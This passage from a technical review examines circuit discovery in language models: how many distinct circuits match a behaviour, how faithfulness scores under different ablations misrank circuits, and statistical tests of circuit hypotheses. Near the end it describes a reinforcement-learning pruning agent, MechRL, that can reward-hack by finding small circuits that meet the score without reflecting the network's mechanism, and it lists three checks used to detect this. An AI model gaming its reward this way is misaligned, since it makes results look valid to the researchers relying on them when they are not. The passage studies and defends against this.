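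Makou and colleagues tried two ways of explaining a network's behaviour. The first was to list all the circuits that reproduce the behaviour, then all the algorithms each circuit could be carrying out. The second was to start from a possible algorithm and look for places in the network that match it. Both gave many valid explanations. A network had several circuits that made no errors, a circuit had several interpretations, and several algorithms matched the network's internal states. The number of explanations grew steeply with the size of the network.

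A Boolean function has so few possible inputs that a circuit can be tested on all of them. More data would therefore not have narrowed the choice between circuits that made no errors on the full set. Having few inputs also makes these functions easy to match, since a function of two variables has only four outputs to get right. A language task with thousands of possible prompts constrains a circuit much more.

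### A search that avoids its earlier circuits

Chen and colleagues looked for the same ambiguity in GPT-2 small. They argue that research on circuits has assumed that each ability has a unique or nearly unique mechanism, and they call this assumption the Functional Anisotropy Hypothesis. To test it, they ran DiscoGP on edges alone, then ran it again with a penalty for reusing edges from the circuits it had already found:

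loss = DiscoGP's loss + λ · (1/|*E*|) · sum over edges *e* in *R* of P(*e* is open)

*R* is the set of edges in earlier circuits, |*E*| is the number of edges in the network, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. DiscoGP's loss still rewards right answers, a small circuit, and a complement that cannot do the task. On IOI, the procedure produced these two circuits:

| | Circuit A | Circuit B |
|---|---|---|
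| Edges | 1,158 | 1,289 |
| Accuracy with all other edges at zero | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy of the network without the circuit | 46.2% | 45.8% |

The circuits share 96 of the 2,351 edges found in either, an overlap of 4.1%. Without the penalty, the overlap was 18.5%. Chen and colleagues describe 4.1% as close to chance, but it is about twice the overlap expected by chance, since two random sets of these sizes would share about 46 edges (1,158 × 1,289 / 32,491), or 1.9%. On Docstring and several tests of grammatical agreement, pairs of circuits overlapped by 5–11%, and each circuit had an accuracy above 91%.

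The two IOI circuits overlap less in their connections than in their nodes. They contain 68% and 73% of the network's nodes, and their node overlap is 64%. Random sets of those sizes would overlap by about 54%, so the node overlap is weak evidence about whether the circuits share a mechanism.

Chen and colleagues conclude that such circuits are all present and active when the network runs normally. This is doubtful, because removing circuit A reduces accuracy to 46%, even though 1,193 of B's 1,289 edges and the rest of the network remain in place. In Wang and colleagues' example of two identical circuits side by side, the second would still do the task after the first was removed. Either the 96 shared edges are essential to both circuits, or B works only when the rest of the network is switched off.

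### Twenty circuits and their common edges

Chen and colleagues then ran 20 searches for each task with the penalty, and another 20 that differed only in their random starting points. The IOI results were:

| | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average size in edges | 987 | 929 |
| Average accuracy | 99.95% | 99.6% |
| Edges in at least one circuit | 6,560 | 7,382 |
| Edges in all 20 circuits | 20 | 11 |

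On the other tasks, between 9 and 37 edges appeared in all 20 circuits when the search used the penalty. Pythia-160M showed a similar pattern, although its IOI circuits had an average accuracy of only 80%.

For IOI, the run-by-run figures suggest that these searches converge on a very small common core, although Chen and colleagues hold that they do not converge on one. With the penalty, the circuits shared 213 edges after two searches, 25 after nine and 11 after sixteen, and the number stayed at 11 for the last four searches. Twenty random sets of about 930 edges would almost certainly share no edge, and these 11 remained even though the penalty discouraged reusing them. The first two circuits in this series overlapped by 13%, so the penalty does not always reduce the overlap to 4%.

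### A circuit of three edges

The 11 edges alone gave an accuracy of over 90%. Chen and colleagues searched through their subsets for the smallest circuit that still worked and found a chain of three edges with an accuracy of 86.7%:

input → first MLP → value input of head 10.7 → output

Head 10.7 is one of the two heads that Wang and colleagues classified as Negative Name Mover Heads, which lower the logit of the right name in the intact network. The chain contains no edges into the head's query or key, so the head should attend equally to every earlier position. If it lowers the logit of each name it attends to, the logit of "John" will fall more than that of "Mary" because "John" occurs twice. The circuit would then have gained another ability from pruning. It would find the right answer by counting names, using a head that normally lowers that answer's logit.

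Chen and colleagues also removed the three edges from the whole network:

| Edges removed | IOI accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100.0% |
| Input → first MLP | 99.9% |
| First MLP → head 10.7 | 99.9% |
| Head 10.7 → output | 99.8% |
| Any two of the three | 31.3–31.6% |
| All three | 31.2% |

They conclude that no single edge is indispensable, which the table supports. But removing any two edges reduces accuracy to about 31%, below the 50% expected from guessing between the two names. The damaged network ranks the wrong name higher on more than two thirds of the prompts, even though more than 32,000 other edges remain. This is hard to explain if GPT-2 small has many independent mechanisms for the task.

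The table is also puzzling. The three edges form a chain, so removing any one of them already breaks it. The large drop after removing a second edge must come from other routes that use these edges, and it is unclear why removing any pair has almost the same effect. The result needs replication before anyone relies on it.

Removing the three edges from the IOI circuits that DiscoGP had already found lowered their average accuracy to 52.3%. When Chen and colleagues excluded the edges from new searches, no circuit exceeded 80% accuracy. Searches that used only ABBA prompts or only BABA prompts did find accurate circuits without the edges, which Chen and colleagues take as evidence that this core is not essential. But when the name order is fixed, a circuit can succeed by copying the name in one position, so these circuits may be doing an easier task.

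### Other search methods and a stricter score

ACDC tests the heads in a layer in numerical order, although the numbers are arbitrary. Chen and colleagues shuffled this order and kept the threshold fixed. With resample ablation, the IOI circuits had an average of 353 edges, and 174 edges appeared in every circuit. With zero ablation, the average was 2,195 edges, but only 302 appeared in every circuit. The order therefore affected which edges were kept under both ablations, but much more under zero ablation.

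EAP involves no random choices, so Chen and colleagues changed the names in the IOI prompts instead. The resulting circuits overlapped less as the researchers kept more edges. These circuits also did poorly on IOI, so they are weaker evidence that several good circuits exist. Their differences resemble the variation between prompt samples that other researchers have found.

The most informative comparison is between two versions of Edge Pruning, one trained on cross-entropy for the right answer and the other on KL divergence from the network's full predictions.

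| Task | Score used in the search | Average size in edges | Accuracy | Edges in every circuit | Lowest overlap between two circuits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | right answer | 320 | 98.7% | 35 | 0.064 |
| IOI | KL divergence | 499 | 97.0% | 226 | 0.340 |
| Docstring | right answer | 1,749 | 99.8% | 329 | 0.109 |
| Docstring | KL divergence | 3,428 | 88.3% | 1,570 | 0.344 |

Chen and colleagues consider the better agreement under KL divergence somewhat misleading. They suggest that using this score keeps edges that help reproduce the network's general output but have little to do with the task. Some of the 226 common edges may well be like this.

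The figures also fit the simpler explanation that a stricter score rules out more circuits. A circuit that finds the right name differently from the network can still have perfect accuracy, but it is less likely to match the network's probabilities for about 50,000 other tokens.

### Why many sets of edges can give the same answer

Chen and colleagues support their experiments with a mathematical argument. Suppose five edges add 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 to a logit difference. There are 32 possible sets of these edges but only 16 possible totals, from 0 to 15, so some sets must have the same total. For example, {1, 4}, {2, 3} and {5} all add up to 5 and share no edges.

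The proof applies this idea to a whole network:

1. Treat a circuit's effect on the logits for each prompt as the sum of fixed contributions from its edges.
2. Round these sums, so that circuits with nearly equal effects fall into the same box.
3. Count the circuits and the boxes. If there are more circuits than boxes, at least two circuits share a box.
4. If a box contains enough circuits, at least two of them have few edges in common.
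5. If the right answer leads by more than twice the largest change in any logit, the circuits give the same answer as the network.

The number of boxes grows quickly with the number of values a circuit has to match. Suppose each circuit has 1,000 edges and its effect on the logit difference lies between −100 and 100. If we divide that range into boxes 0.2 wide, there are about 1,000 boxes for one prompt, a million for two and 10^(3*n*) for *n* prompts. GPT-2 small has about 10^1937 possible circuits of 1,000 edges, so two of them must match on as many as 645 prompts, but those two might differ by a single edge. If the two circuits can overlap by at most 5%, the counting condition in the proof holds for only seven prompts. If they also have to match on the logits of the whole vocabulary, the condition fails even for one prompt.

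Circuits with low overlap may exist well beyond these limits, since the proof gives only a sufficient condition. Its assumptions are questionable. It ignores layer normalisation and assumes that the contributions of edges add up, even though these circuits leave out about 97% of the network. Pairs of edges with a joint effect, such as those in OR gates, violate this second assumption. The proof also assumes that the circuits' logits stay close to the network's. The counting argument shows only that two circuits match each other, and both could be wrong in the same way.

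The argument makes it plausible that many circuits will pass a test with few requirements, but it does not show that GPT-2 small has several separate mechanisms for IOI.

### Seventy-five circuits for one copying task

Makou and colleagues also found circuits with different edges but came to a different conclusion. In their main task, a prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten more random words and then the first five again. The model has to continue with the target. They sorted words by their frequency in The Pile, the Pythia models' training data, and generated prompts from four frequency bands and a mixed control set. All words were in lower case, with similar lengths across bands.

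They ran ACDC on three fresh samples for each of the five sets of prompts, in five models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits. Circuits for different sets of prompts contained different edges, and those for rarer words were larger. These differences could mean that the models copy rare and common words by different mechanisms.

Further tests pointed to a single mechanism. Edges that appeared only in the circuits for one band also helped with words from the other bands. The edges that most bands shared recovered at least 99% of the circuits' accuracy in every model except the smallest. Makou and colleagues also swapped internal signals between prompts from different bands and found them interchangeable. They call the misleading difference in structure phantom specialization. They attribute it to redundant edges, because small differences between prompts can change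 which of these edges ACDC keeps.

A negative result like this is convincing only if the tests can detect separate mechanisms where they exist. Makou and colleagues therefore trained small transformers either to copy a word from the prompt or to ignore the prompt and give a memorised answer, depending on a cue. In six of these models, ablations confirmed that the two behaviours relied on different components, and the same tests detected the difference. On the copying task, the tests would probably have missed an advantage of less than 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. A smaller experiment on subject–verb agreement gave similar results, though it did not include all the tests.

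The transfer between bands is weaker evidence than the exchange of signals, because any general copying mechanism should work for both rare and common words. Two different mechanisms could therefore both pass the transfer test. Makou and colleagues also compared whole edges, without separating token positions or the features inside a component, so the models could still specialise at those levels.

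Their results depended on keeping only the edges that ACDC had chosen (edge-level evaluation) rather than every outgoing edge of the components involved (source-level evaluation). Suppose one circuit consists of the edge *u* → *v* and another of the edge *u* → *w*. A source-level test keeps both edges in both cases, so it tests the same network twice and cannot show whether the choice of edge matters.

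The measured agreement also depends on how researchers define a common core. Keeping only the edges shared by all five sets of prompts had given accuracies of at most 0.62, far below those from keeping the edges shared by most bands. An edge that each search finds with 90% probability has only a 12% chance of appearing in all 20 of Chen and colleagues' circuits, so their count of 11 common edges may understate how much the searches agree. But occasional omissions cannot explain an overlap of 18.5% between just two circuits.

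### Node pruning from five starting points

Haider and colleagues report much better agreement for node pruning. They ran it on IOI in Llama-3.2-1B from five random starting masks. It kept 58 of the model's 512 attention heads, nearly all of them in the later layers, and the selection was highly consistent between runs. The share of each layer removed also varied little. They show these results in plots and don't give a figure for the overlap. For comparison, two random sets of 58 heads would share only six or seven on average.

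Several features of the method may favour agreement. Its loss includes KL divergence, its replacement values come from corrupted prompts, and it has no penalty for reusing components. The prompts also stayed the same. Most importantly, the method selects nodes and keeps every connection between them, so it cannot test whether different sets of edges would have worked equally well. The result is therefore compatible with the low edge overlap in GPT-2 small.

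### Three explanations for low overlap

Two circuits can have the same score but share few edges for at least three reasons, and more than one may apply to the same network.

The network may contain several real mechanisms, in which case disabling one should leave the others able to do the task. The parallel pathways in Llama-2 7B look like an example, and backup heads come close. Chen and colleagues' two IOI circuits do not fit this pattern, because removing either one reduces the network to guessing.

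The circuits may instead be different parts of one mechanism. Suppose 50 parallel edges carry the same signal and any 20 of them are enough to produce the right answer. There are about 47 trillion ways to choose 20, and two random choices share eight edges on average, an overlap of 25% (intersection over union). An edge from one circuit would then also be useful in another, as Makou and colleagues found. Chen and colleagues eventually favour a similar view, in which a dense, partly redundant computation produces the behaviour and each circuit captures only some of it.

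Finally, the score may be too weak to distinguish between circuits, even when the network does not use some of them. This is a serious possibility for the main GPT-2 small results, which combine zero ablation with a choice between two answers. ACDC's circuits agreed more under resample ablation, and Edge Pruning's agreed more under KL divergence. Even then, two Edge Pruning circuits for IOI overlapped by only 34%, so a stricter score rules out some circuits but still leaves more than one.

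## Whether the higher score goes to the better circuit

When a search returns several circuits of the same size, researchers usually keep the one with the highest faithfulness score. To check whether that circuit is the best one, they need another way to judge the circuits. They can compare each with a circuit they already know, or measure how well each reproduces the network's behaviour on new prompts.

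### What a score can be checked against

| Standard | What researchers know in advance | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-found circuits | a circuit that people worked out in a trained language model | shared nodes or edges |
| Tracr | the program compiled into a small transformer | whether a search recovers the program's edges |
| InterpBench | the circuit specified for a small, semi-synthetic transformer | whether a search recovers that circuit |
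| MIB | a fixed set of tasks, with private test prompts | faithfulness at ten circuit sizes |

Circuits found by hand come from the models researchers want to understand, but people may have identified them incorrectly. Tracr's small, tidy networks remove most of that doubt because their circuits are known. InterpBench, which Gupta and colleagues introduced in 2024, also uses small networks with known circuits. Geng and colleagues point out that even these networks lack the full complexity of the mechanisms a language model learns in training.

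Even when the algorithm is known, it can be unclear which edges belong in the circuit. Miller and colleagues showed that the smallest working circuit in Tracr networks depends on the ablation. InterpBench has a similar difficulty because its own test keeps whole nodes. Geng and colleagues had to keep every outgoing edge of each node in the circuit to express InterpBench's circuits as edges. In one network, this increased the circuit from 30 listed edges to 587. The larger circuit gave the same answers as the original node circuit at every position they checked, but most of its edges are not in InterpBench's description of the mechanism.

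MIB, the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, lets researchers compare search methods on the same tasks. Its two summary measures are both areas calculated from faithfulness scores, so a method that exploits faithfulness would do well on them. Researchers therefore cannot use these measures to test whether higher faithfulness scores go to better circuits.

One could also judge a circuit by its practical use. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) describe the CircuitKIT software in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*. They use circuits to decide which parts of a model to delete, then test the smaller model on standard benchmarks and compare the result with simpler rules, such as deleting the parts with the smallest weights. This is a test of compression more than of explanation. A benchmark tests many abilities that a circuit for one task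 need not include, so a correct circuit could still be a poor guide to what to delete. Seth and colleagues warn against using their case studies to rank search methods in general.

### Overlap with a reference circuit

Many studies measure success by overlap with a reference circuit. One example is *PAHQ* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which speeds up ACDC by doing most of its arithmetic at low precision. Its main measure is the probability that a random edge from the reference circuit ranks above a random edge from outside it. The paper describes this as a way to assess faithfulness, although the measure does not compare outputs. It also reports an output-based measure in an appendix.

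A circuit can score well on overlap and badly on faithfulness. Hanna and colleagues looked for the smallest EAP circuit that contained at least 90% of the nodes in the hand-found IOI circuit. Its faithfulness was 0%, and the equivalent circuit for Greater-Than reached only 51%. Having the right nodes is of little use if the edges that carry information to them are missing. On subject–verb agreement, an EAP circuit of about 250 edges overlapped more with the circuit from real ablations than the EAP-IG circuit did, yet it was much less faithful. It probably lacked the crucial edge from the input to the first MLP, which counts no more towards overlap than any other edge.

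Overlap and faithfulness can still be correlated, despite these examples. For each of nine tasks, Hanna and colleagues also took the smallest circuit they had found with a faithfulness of at least 85%. They measured the overlap between each pair of circuits and ran each circuit on the other's task. Faithfulness on the other task had a correlation of 0.86 with node overlap and 0.83 with edge overlap.

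Much of that correlation comes from easy cases, where two circuits either share almost nothing and score poorly on each other's tasks or are nearly identical and score well. Between these extremes, overlap predicts the scores poorly. The circuits for capitals and for naming categories had a node overlap of 0.58. The category circuit scored 0.61 on capitals, but the capitals circuit scored only 0.2 on categories. Two variants of Greater-Than had a similar overlap, 0.64, and each circuit scored well on the other's task.

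No symmetrical measure could predict both results for capitals and categories. Hanna and colleagues therefore also measured the share of one circuit's nodes or edges that the other contains. This reflected the advantage of the category circuit, which is much larger than the others, but overestimated how well some other pairs would transfer.

Hanna and colleagues conclude that researchers should measure faithfulness directly. That is sound advice for anyone who wants to know whether a circuit reproduces the behaviour. But they use faithfulness as the standard for judging circuits, so their argument cannot establish that the more faithful of two circuits is closer to the network's mechanism.

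### When the reference is in doubt

Seth and colleagues ran six search methods on IOI in GPT-2 small and compared the 15 highest-ranked nodes from each with 15 heads from the hand-found circuit. They also scored the circuits with two kinds of ablation:

| Search method | Faithfulness, corrupted-prompt values | Faithfulness, zeros | Known heads found, out of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 1.00 | 0.88 | 9 |
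| EAP-IG | 1.00 | 0.70 | 9 |
| EAP-GP (a variant of EAP-IG) | 1.00 | 0.22 | 10 |
| ACDC | 0.21 | 0.04 | 2 |
| IBCircuit (a trained mask) | 0.49 | 0.71 | 5 |
| CD-T (contextual decomposition) | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0 |

When ablation used values from corrupted prompts, the methods that found the most known heads also produced the most faithful circuits. When it used zeros, the circuit with the highest faithfulness score had none of the known heads among its top nodes, and the method that found the most known heads came second to last. Seth and colleagues attribute ACDC's poor results to the way the comparison forced its set of edges into a fixed number of nodes.

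The zero for CD-T means less than it appears to, because only three of its top 15 nodes could have matched. The other 12 were GPT-2 small's MLPs, and the hand-found IOI circuit contains no MLPs. Hanna and colleagues left MLPs out of their own overlap measurements on IOI for this reason. The faithfulness scores also cover CD-T's whole circuit, which probably has more than 15 nodes, since an EAP-IG circuit that the toolkit found for the same task had 46. CD-T's circuit may therefore include some of the known heads further down its ranking.

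A search scored on its overlap with a reference circuit can lose points for finding something that people left out. The hand-found IOI circuit failed its discoverers' hardest completeness test, and the role of the MLPs in it remains unclear. The reference circuit for Docstring is worse. When Geng and colleagues isolated its 24 edges, it gave the network's answer on only 34% of new prompts. Circuits of the same size from ACDC averaged 36%, and those from a trained mask averaged 37%. Overlap with such a reference is weak evidence of whether a search has found the mechanism.

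### Comparing circuits of equal size

Geng and colleagues judge circuits by their behaviour instead of relying on a reference. They score each circuit on 100 validation prompts and measure its answers on 100 others. The score is usually KL divergence, where lower means more faithful. The behavioural measure, *Q*, is how often the circuit's answer matches the network's, except on Greater-Than, where it is the share of completions with a later year.

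For two circuits of equal size, call the one with the higher *Q* circuit *B* (better) and the other *W* (worse). The pair is misranked if

*Q*(*B*) > *Q*(*W*), but faithfulness(*W*) > faithfulness(*B*)

Suppose *B* gives the network's answer on 97% of the test prompts and *W* on 95%, but the average KL divergence is 0.25 for *B* and 0.20 for *W*. Anyone choosing by KL divergence would take *W* and lose 2 percentage points of agreement. Comparing circuits of equal size matters because a larger circuit tends to do better on both measures.

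Geng and colleagues always measure *Q* with resample ablation. For each test prompt, all circuits get their replacement values from the same three prompts, called donors. They calculate the faithfulness score with resampled values, means or zeros, without changing the circuits or *Q*. They include pairs with equal *Q* in the total but never count them as misranked.

The experiments cover 14 tasks. Four use trained language models with circuits found by hand: IOI (963 edges), Greater-Than (235 edges), Docstring (24 edges) and Acronym (8 attention heads), which involves predicting an acronym's letters. The other ten use InterpBench networks, whose converted circuits have 72 to 587 edges.

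### Random changes to a known circuit

In their first experiment, Geng and colleagues altered each reference circuit without using a search. They removed some of its parts at random and added the same number from outside it. They replaced a single part, or 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% or 75% of the circuit, and made 30 versions for each amount where possible. Agreement generally fell as they replaced more. On IOI it was 99% for the reference circuit, 95% with 5% of the edges replaced, 66% with 20% and 48% with 75%.

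These circuits provide a check that depends less on the exact value of *Q*. If researchers have found the right circuit or built it into the network, randomly swapping many of its edges should seldom produce a better explanation. Yet such changes often improved the score under zero ablation. In one InterpBench network, replacing 75% of the edges reduced average agreement from 99.9% to 10.8%, but all 30 damaged circuits scored better than the reference under zero ablation. Resample ablation ranked all 30 below the reference.

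On IOI, mean ablation ranked the circuits wrongly in 25 of 30 comparisons between the hand-found circuit and one with 5% of its edges randomly replaced. When half of the edges were replaced, it made no mistakes.

Resample ablation did far better here. Across all 14 tasks, it misranked 81 of 2,399 comparisons between a reference and an altered version, and none of the 81 involved a difference of 5 points or more. It made some larger errors when comparing two altered circuits. In the trained language models, it misranked 2,879 of 50,535 such pairs, with a median loss of 1 point, and 333 of these errors cost at least 5 points. Zero ablation misranked 16,234 pairs, with a median loss of 14 points.

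### Circuits from four search methods

The second experiment used circuits from real searches. Geng and colleagues ran EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and Edge-SP, a version of subnetwork probing that trains a mask over edges. They ran each method 30 times on each of the 14 tasks, with 100 prompts per run, which produced 1,680 circuits. They cut every circuit to the size of the task's reference circuit, removed duplicates and compared each circuit only with others from the same method and task.

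The table shows how often KL divergence misranked pairs in the trained language models. The average loss, in percentage points of *Q*, is in brackets.

| Search method | Resampled values | Means | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% (1.8) | 23.1% (2.6) | 44.1% (4.1) |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% (1.1) | 46.2% (1.5) | 37.6% (1.4) |
| ACDC | 20.6% (0.9) | 25.2% (1.3) | 39.9% (1.4) |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% (2.0) | 18.8% (4.3) | 42.9% (11.8) |

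The table's percentages include pairs with equal *Q*, so they understate how close some results are to chance. Of the 5,316 pairs, 822 had equal *Q*. Among the other 4,494, where a coin toss would misrank half, KL divergence misranked 21% with resampled values, 33% with means and 49% with zeros. With zero ablation, the score was almost no help in predicting which of two discovered circuits would agree more often with the network under resampling.

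Excluding pairs with equal *Q* also narrows the gap between the two groups of tasks. Geng and colleagues report misranking rates under resampling of 18.0% in the trained language models and 8.7% in InterpBench, but more than a third of the InterpBench pairs were tied. Without ties, the rates are 21% and 14%.

Two other scores also misranked circuits in the trained language models. Under resampling, logit difference misranked 16.4% of pairs, and the difference in probability between right and wrong answers misranked 17.6%. As used in these tests, both scores increase with the circuit's lead for the right answer, even when that lead exceeds the network's own. Across the three kinds of ablation, all three scores ranked the worse circuit higher in 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons, with a loss of at least 5 points in 144 of them. Agreement between the scores therefore does not guarantee that the higher-ranked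 circuit is better, especially since all three scores came from the same runs of the circuits.

### How large the errors are

Misranking was more common among the discovered circuits than among the randomly altered ones, but it usually led to a smaller loss. The random changes produced circuits that varied widely in quality, while repeated runs of one search tend to produce circuits that behave almost alike. Under resampling, the median loss for a misranked pair of discovered circuits was 0.67 points. The loss was 5 points or more in 36 of the 959 misranked pairs, and those 36 were less than 1% of all the pairs compared.

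A difference of 0.67 points may be due to chance. Each circuit ran on 100 test prompts with three donors each, for 300 runs in total. On tasks with one answer per prompt, 0.67 points is two answers out of 300. Suppose *B* alone matches the network on six runs, *W* alone matches it on four, and both match or both fail on the other 290. If the circuits were equally good and those ten runs were independent, a split at least this uneven would occur about 75% of the time. Geng and colleagues set no minimum difference when counting misranked pairs, so the score may have been right and *Q* wrong for some of those pairs.

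*Q* also ignores how much more likely one answer was than the other. Suppose the network gives "Mary" 51% and "John" 49%. One circuit gives them 49% and 51%, so its answer differs from the network's, but its KL divergence is only about 0.001. Another gives them 70% and 30%, so its answer matches the network's, but its divergence is about 0.08. If these were typical of the two circuits, the pair would count as misranked, though one could reasonably call the circuit with the lower divergence the more faithful copy. Geng and colleagues reply that the losses are sometimes large, but this is true mainly for means and zeros.

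Those larger losses are hard to interpret because *Q* always uses resampled values, so a comparison with zero ablation changes both the measure and the ablation. A circuit that does well with zeros may use some of its edges to signal that a name comes next, while another of the same size uses them to choose between the names. The second would rank higher in the experiment, but whether it is better depends on what the circuit has to explain. Some of the misranking under zero and mean ablation is therefore another instance of the earlier finding that different ablations favour different circuits. This does not explain the InterpBench case in which zero ablation favoured 30 badly damaged circuits over the one its designers had specified.

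High agreement also does not prove that a circuit is right. On nine of the ten InterpBench tasks, EAP-IG's circuits had a higher average *Q* than the reference built from the known mechanism, and on the tenth they tied at 100%. These circuits might contain the known mechanism along with other useful edges, or reach the same answers in another way. In another of the networks, circuits still agreed with the network on 90% of answers after random edges replaced three quarters of the reference. Geng and colleagues say that they have shown a failure to rank circuits by behaviour, and that matching the behaviour does not establish the mechanism.

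The Docstring results call for particular caution because every Docstring circuit disagrees with the network on most prompts. They account for 294 of the 959 misranked pairs under resampling. The other 665 come from tasks where the circuits mostly work, so the overall finding does not depend on Docstring. Under resampling, KL divergence reliably identifies badly damaged circuits, but not the best of several good ones.

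### Context distortion

Geng and colleagues attribute misranking to context distortion, their term for how ablation changes the inputs to components inside a circuit. These changes can affect two circuits differently. Suppose circuit *B* contains a head that copies the right name only if it receives a steady signal from a component outside the circuit. Zero ablation removes that signal, so the head stops copying the name. Circuit *W* uses a weaker head that doesn't need such a signal, so *W* scores higher even though the network normally relies on the head in *B*.

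If distortion causes the misranking, putting back some of the intact network's signals should let *B* score higher. Geng and colleagues tested this on 100 misranked pairs from the four search methods, half from trained language models and half from InterpBench. The circuits in each pair differed in *Q* by at least 0.5 points, and KL divergence misranked them on both the validation and the test prompts. Fifty of the pairs were misranked under resampling, 25 under means and 25 under zeros.

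For each pair, they grouped the excluded edges by the component that receives them. They then chose some of these groups at random and replaced the ablated signals with those from the intact network on the same prompt:

signal on edge *e* =
- the circuit's current value, if *e* is in the circuit
- the intact network's value, if *e* is outside the circuit and in a restored group
- the ablated value, otherwise

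They tried ten random selections with 80% of the groups restored, then ten each with 40%, 20%, 10% and 5%. After a selection succeeded, they drew the next, smaller ones from its groups. A restoration counted only if it reversed the ranking on the validation prompts and then on the test prompts.

| Groups restored | Reversed on validation prompts | Also reversed on test prompts | Median number of edges restored |
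|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 92 of 100 | 92 | 283 |
| 40% | 88 | 87 | 128 |
| 20% | 84 | 82 | 83.5 |
| 10% | 76 | 66 | 31 |
| 5% | 72 | 60 | 17 |

At least one restoration reversed the ranking in 96 of the 100 cases, including 49 of the 50 misranked under resampling. Restoring 5% of the groups, usually the inputs of a single component, was enough in 60 cases. Geng and colleagues conclude that values from real prompts can also distort a circuit's context, because a signal that is normal in one sentence may be disruptive in another.

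### What the restorations can and cannot explain

The experiment shows that the ranking of these circuits depends on the surrounding signals, sometimes on very few of them. It gives weaker evidence that the restorations corrected an error.

One reason is that each case allowed up to 50 attempts and needed only one success. If each attempt had only a 5% chance of reversing the ranking, and the attempts were independent, about 92% of cases would succeed. Even the 92 successes at the 80% level are what one would expect from ten independent attempts per case with a 22% chance each. The test prompts rule out restorations that worked only on the validation prompts by chance, but many arbitrary changes might still reverse the ranking of two circuits with similar scores.

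The restored signals can also erase a real difference between the circuits. Suppose *W* scores higher because it contains an important edge that *B* lacks. If the restoration includes that edge, *B* receives the intact network's signal on it, while *W* keeps computing its own. The ranking may then reverse, even if the original score correctly penalised the omission. Geng and colleagues concede the related point that restored signals may supply information the circuit would not compute on its own, and they do not propose restoration as a new score.

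The natural control is to run the same search on pairs that the score had ranked correctly, looking for restorations that make the worse circuit score higher. It would use the same number of attempts and the same check on test prompts. If this succeeded in, say, 20 of 100 cases, restoration would seem to move rankings towards the better circuit, whereas 95 successes would mean the original result shows only that the rankings are easy to change. Geng and colleagues do not report this control. They also state that they ran no matched random controls and did not test whether the location of the restored signals mattered.

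Most of the selected differences were small. The average was 3.4 points, but four Acronym pairs, with differences of 20 to 66 points, account for nearly half of the total. Restorations reversed the ranking in all four. These differences are too large for sampling error in *Q* to explain the original misranking, so the four pairs are better evidence of a fault in the score than the many pairs with differences near 1 point. Without the control, however, they do not establish that context distortion caused the misranking.

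## Tests and search rules that expose a misleading score

When the highest-scoring circuit may be the wrong one, researchers need other evidence. They can test a finished circuit further, or change the search so that a misleading circuit no longer scores well.

### Five statistical tests

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) turns claims about a circuit into null hypotheses, which researchers accept until the data make them implausible. In the table, "score" means the task measure on one prompt, such as the logit difference on IOI.

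| Test | Null hypothesis | What rejecting it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | circuit and network are about equally likely to outscore each other on a prompt | one of them does consistently better |
| Independence | the complement's scores are unrelated to the network's | the complement still carries information about the task |
| Minimality | deleting a given edge matters more than at least 90% of deletions of useless edges | the edge is unnecessary |
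| Sufficiency | the circuit is more faithful than fewer than 90% of random circuits | its faithfulness is unusual |
| Partial necessity | removing the circuit does more damage than removing at most 90% of random circuits | its removal is unusually harmful |

A circuit passes equivalence, independence and minimality if researchers cannot reject the null hypothesis. It passes sufficiency and partial necessity if they can.

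The minimality test requires an estimate of how much deleting a useless edge changes the score. To get one, Shi and colleagues add a random path from input to output to the circuit, delete one of the new edges and record the change in score. They repeat this 1,000 or 10,000 times, then compare the results with the change from deleting each of the circuit's original edges.

Shi and colleagues tested six circuits that earlier researchers had used as references. Both Tracr circuits passed equivalence, independence and minimality, as one would hope for circuits built into the network. The induction circuit, which completes a repeated name in a small transformer, passed independence and minimality. The Docstring circuit passed only minimality, and the IOI and Greater-Than circuits in GPT-2 small failed all three tests. Deleting about half of the edges in the Greater-Than circuit and a fifth of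 those in the IOI circuit had little effect on faithfulness.

All four circuits found by hand did well on sufficiency. The IOI and Greater-Than circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the network's edges, and the Docstring and induction circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 30%. The four circuits are far from arbitrary, even though most failed the stricter tests.

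In the partial necessity test, ablating the IOI or Greater-Than circuit with values from corrupted prompts did more damage than ablating the whole network. The earlier example with three components shows how this can happen. On prompt A, the components contribute +1, −1 and +0.2, and on prompt B they contribute −1, +1 and +0.2. Replacing only component 1 on prompt A with its value from B changes the output from +0.2 to −1.8. Replacing all three leaves it at +0.2, because the network gives the same output on both prompts. Since a large effect can come from disrupting contributions that cancel each other, Shi and colleagues conclude that this kind of test is not enough to judge a circuit.

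The equivalence test would expose component 1 as a false circuit, because component 1 alone outscores the network on both prompts. But the test counts only how often the circuit outscores the network, not by how much. A circuit whose logit difference is 3 above the network's on half the prompts and 3 below it on the rest would pass, while one that is 0.001 below on every prompt would fail if the sample were large enough. The independence test can also pass a circuit that the task doesn't require. If the complement gave the right answer by the same margin on every prompt, its scores would be unrelated to the network's, so the circuit would pass even though the complement could do the task without it.

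Small samples also make the equivalence and independence tests easier to pass, because they make the null hypothesis harder to reject. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their tests miss a real difference for this reason.

### Three checks for reward hacking

*MechRL* trains an agent to remove edges from GPT-2 small, starting with the 3,000 edges that EAP-IG ranks highest. Its reward follows changes in this quantity:

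*w* · (1 − *k*/3000) − λ · max(0, τ − *f*)

Here *k* is the number of edges left, *f* is faithfulness based on KL divergence, and τ is the target for *f*. The constants *w* and λ set the weight of each term, with λ much larger than *w*. Once *f* reaches the target, only size matters. A small circuit that works because ablation has removed an opposing component therefore earns as much as a small circuit that the network uses. To detect this form of reward hacking, *MechRL* applies three checks:

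- Recovery: the circuit should contain the heads and MLPs that people found by hand.
- Necessity: ablating the circuit in the full network should destroy the behaviour.
- Specificity: a random subgraph with the same number of edges should be unfaithful.

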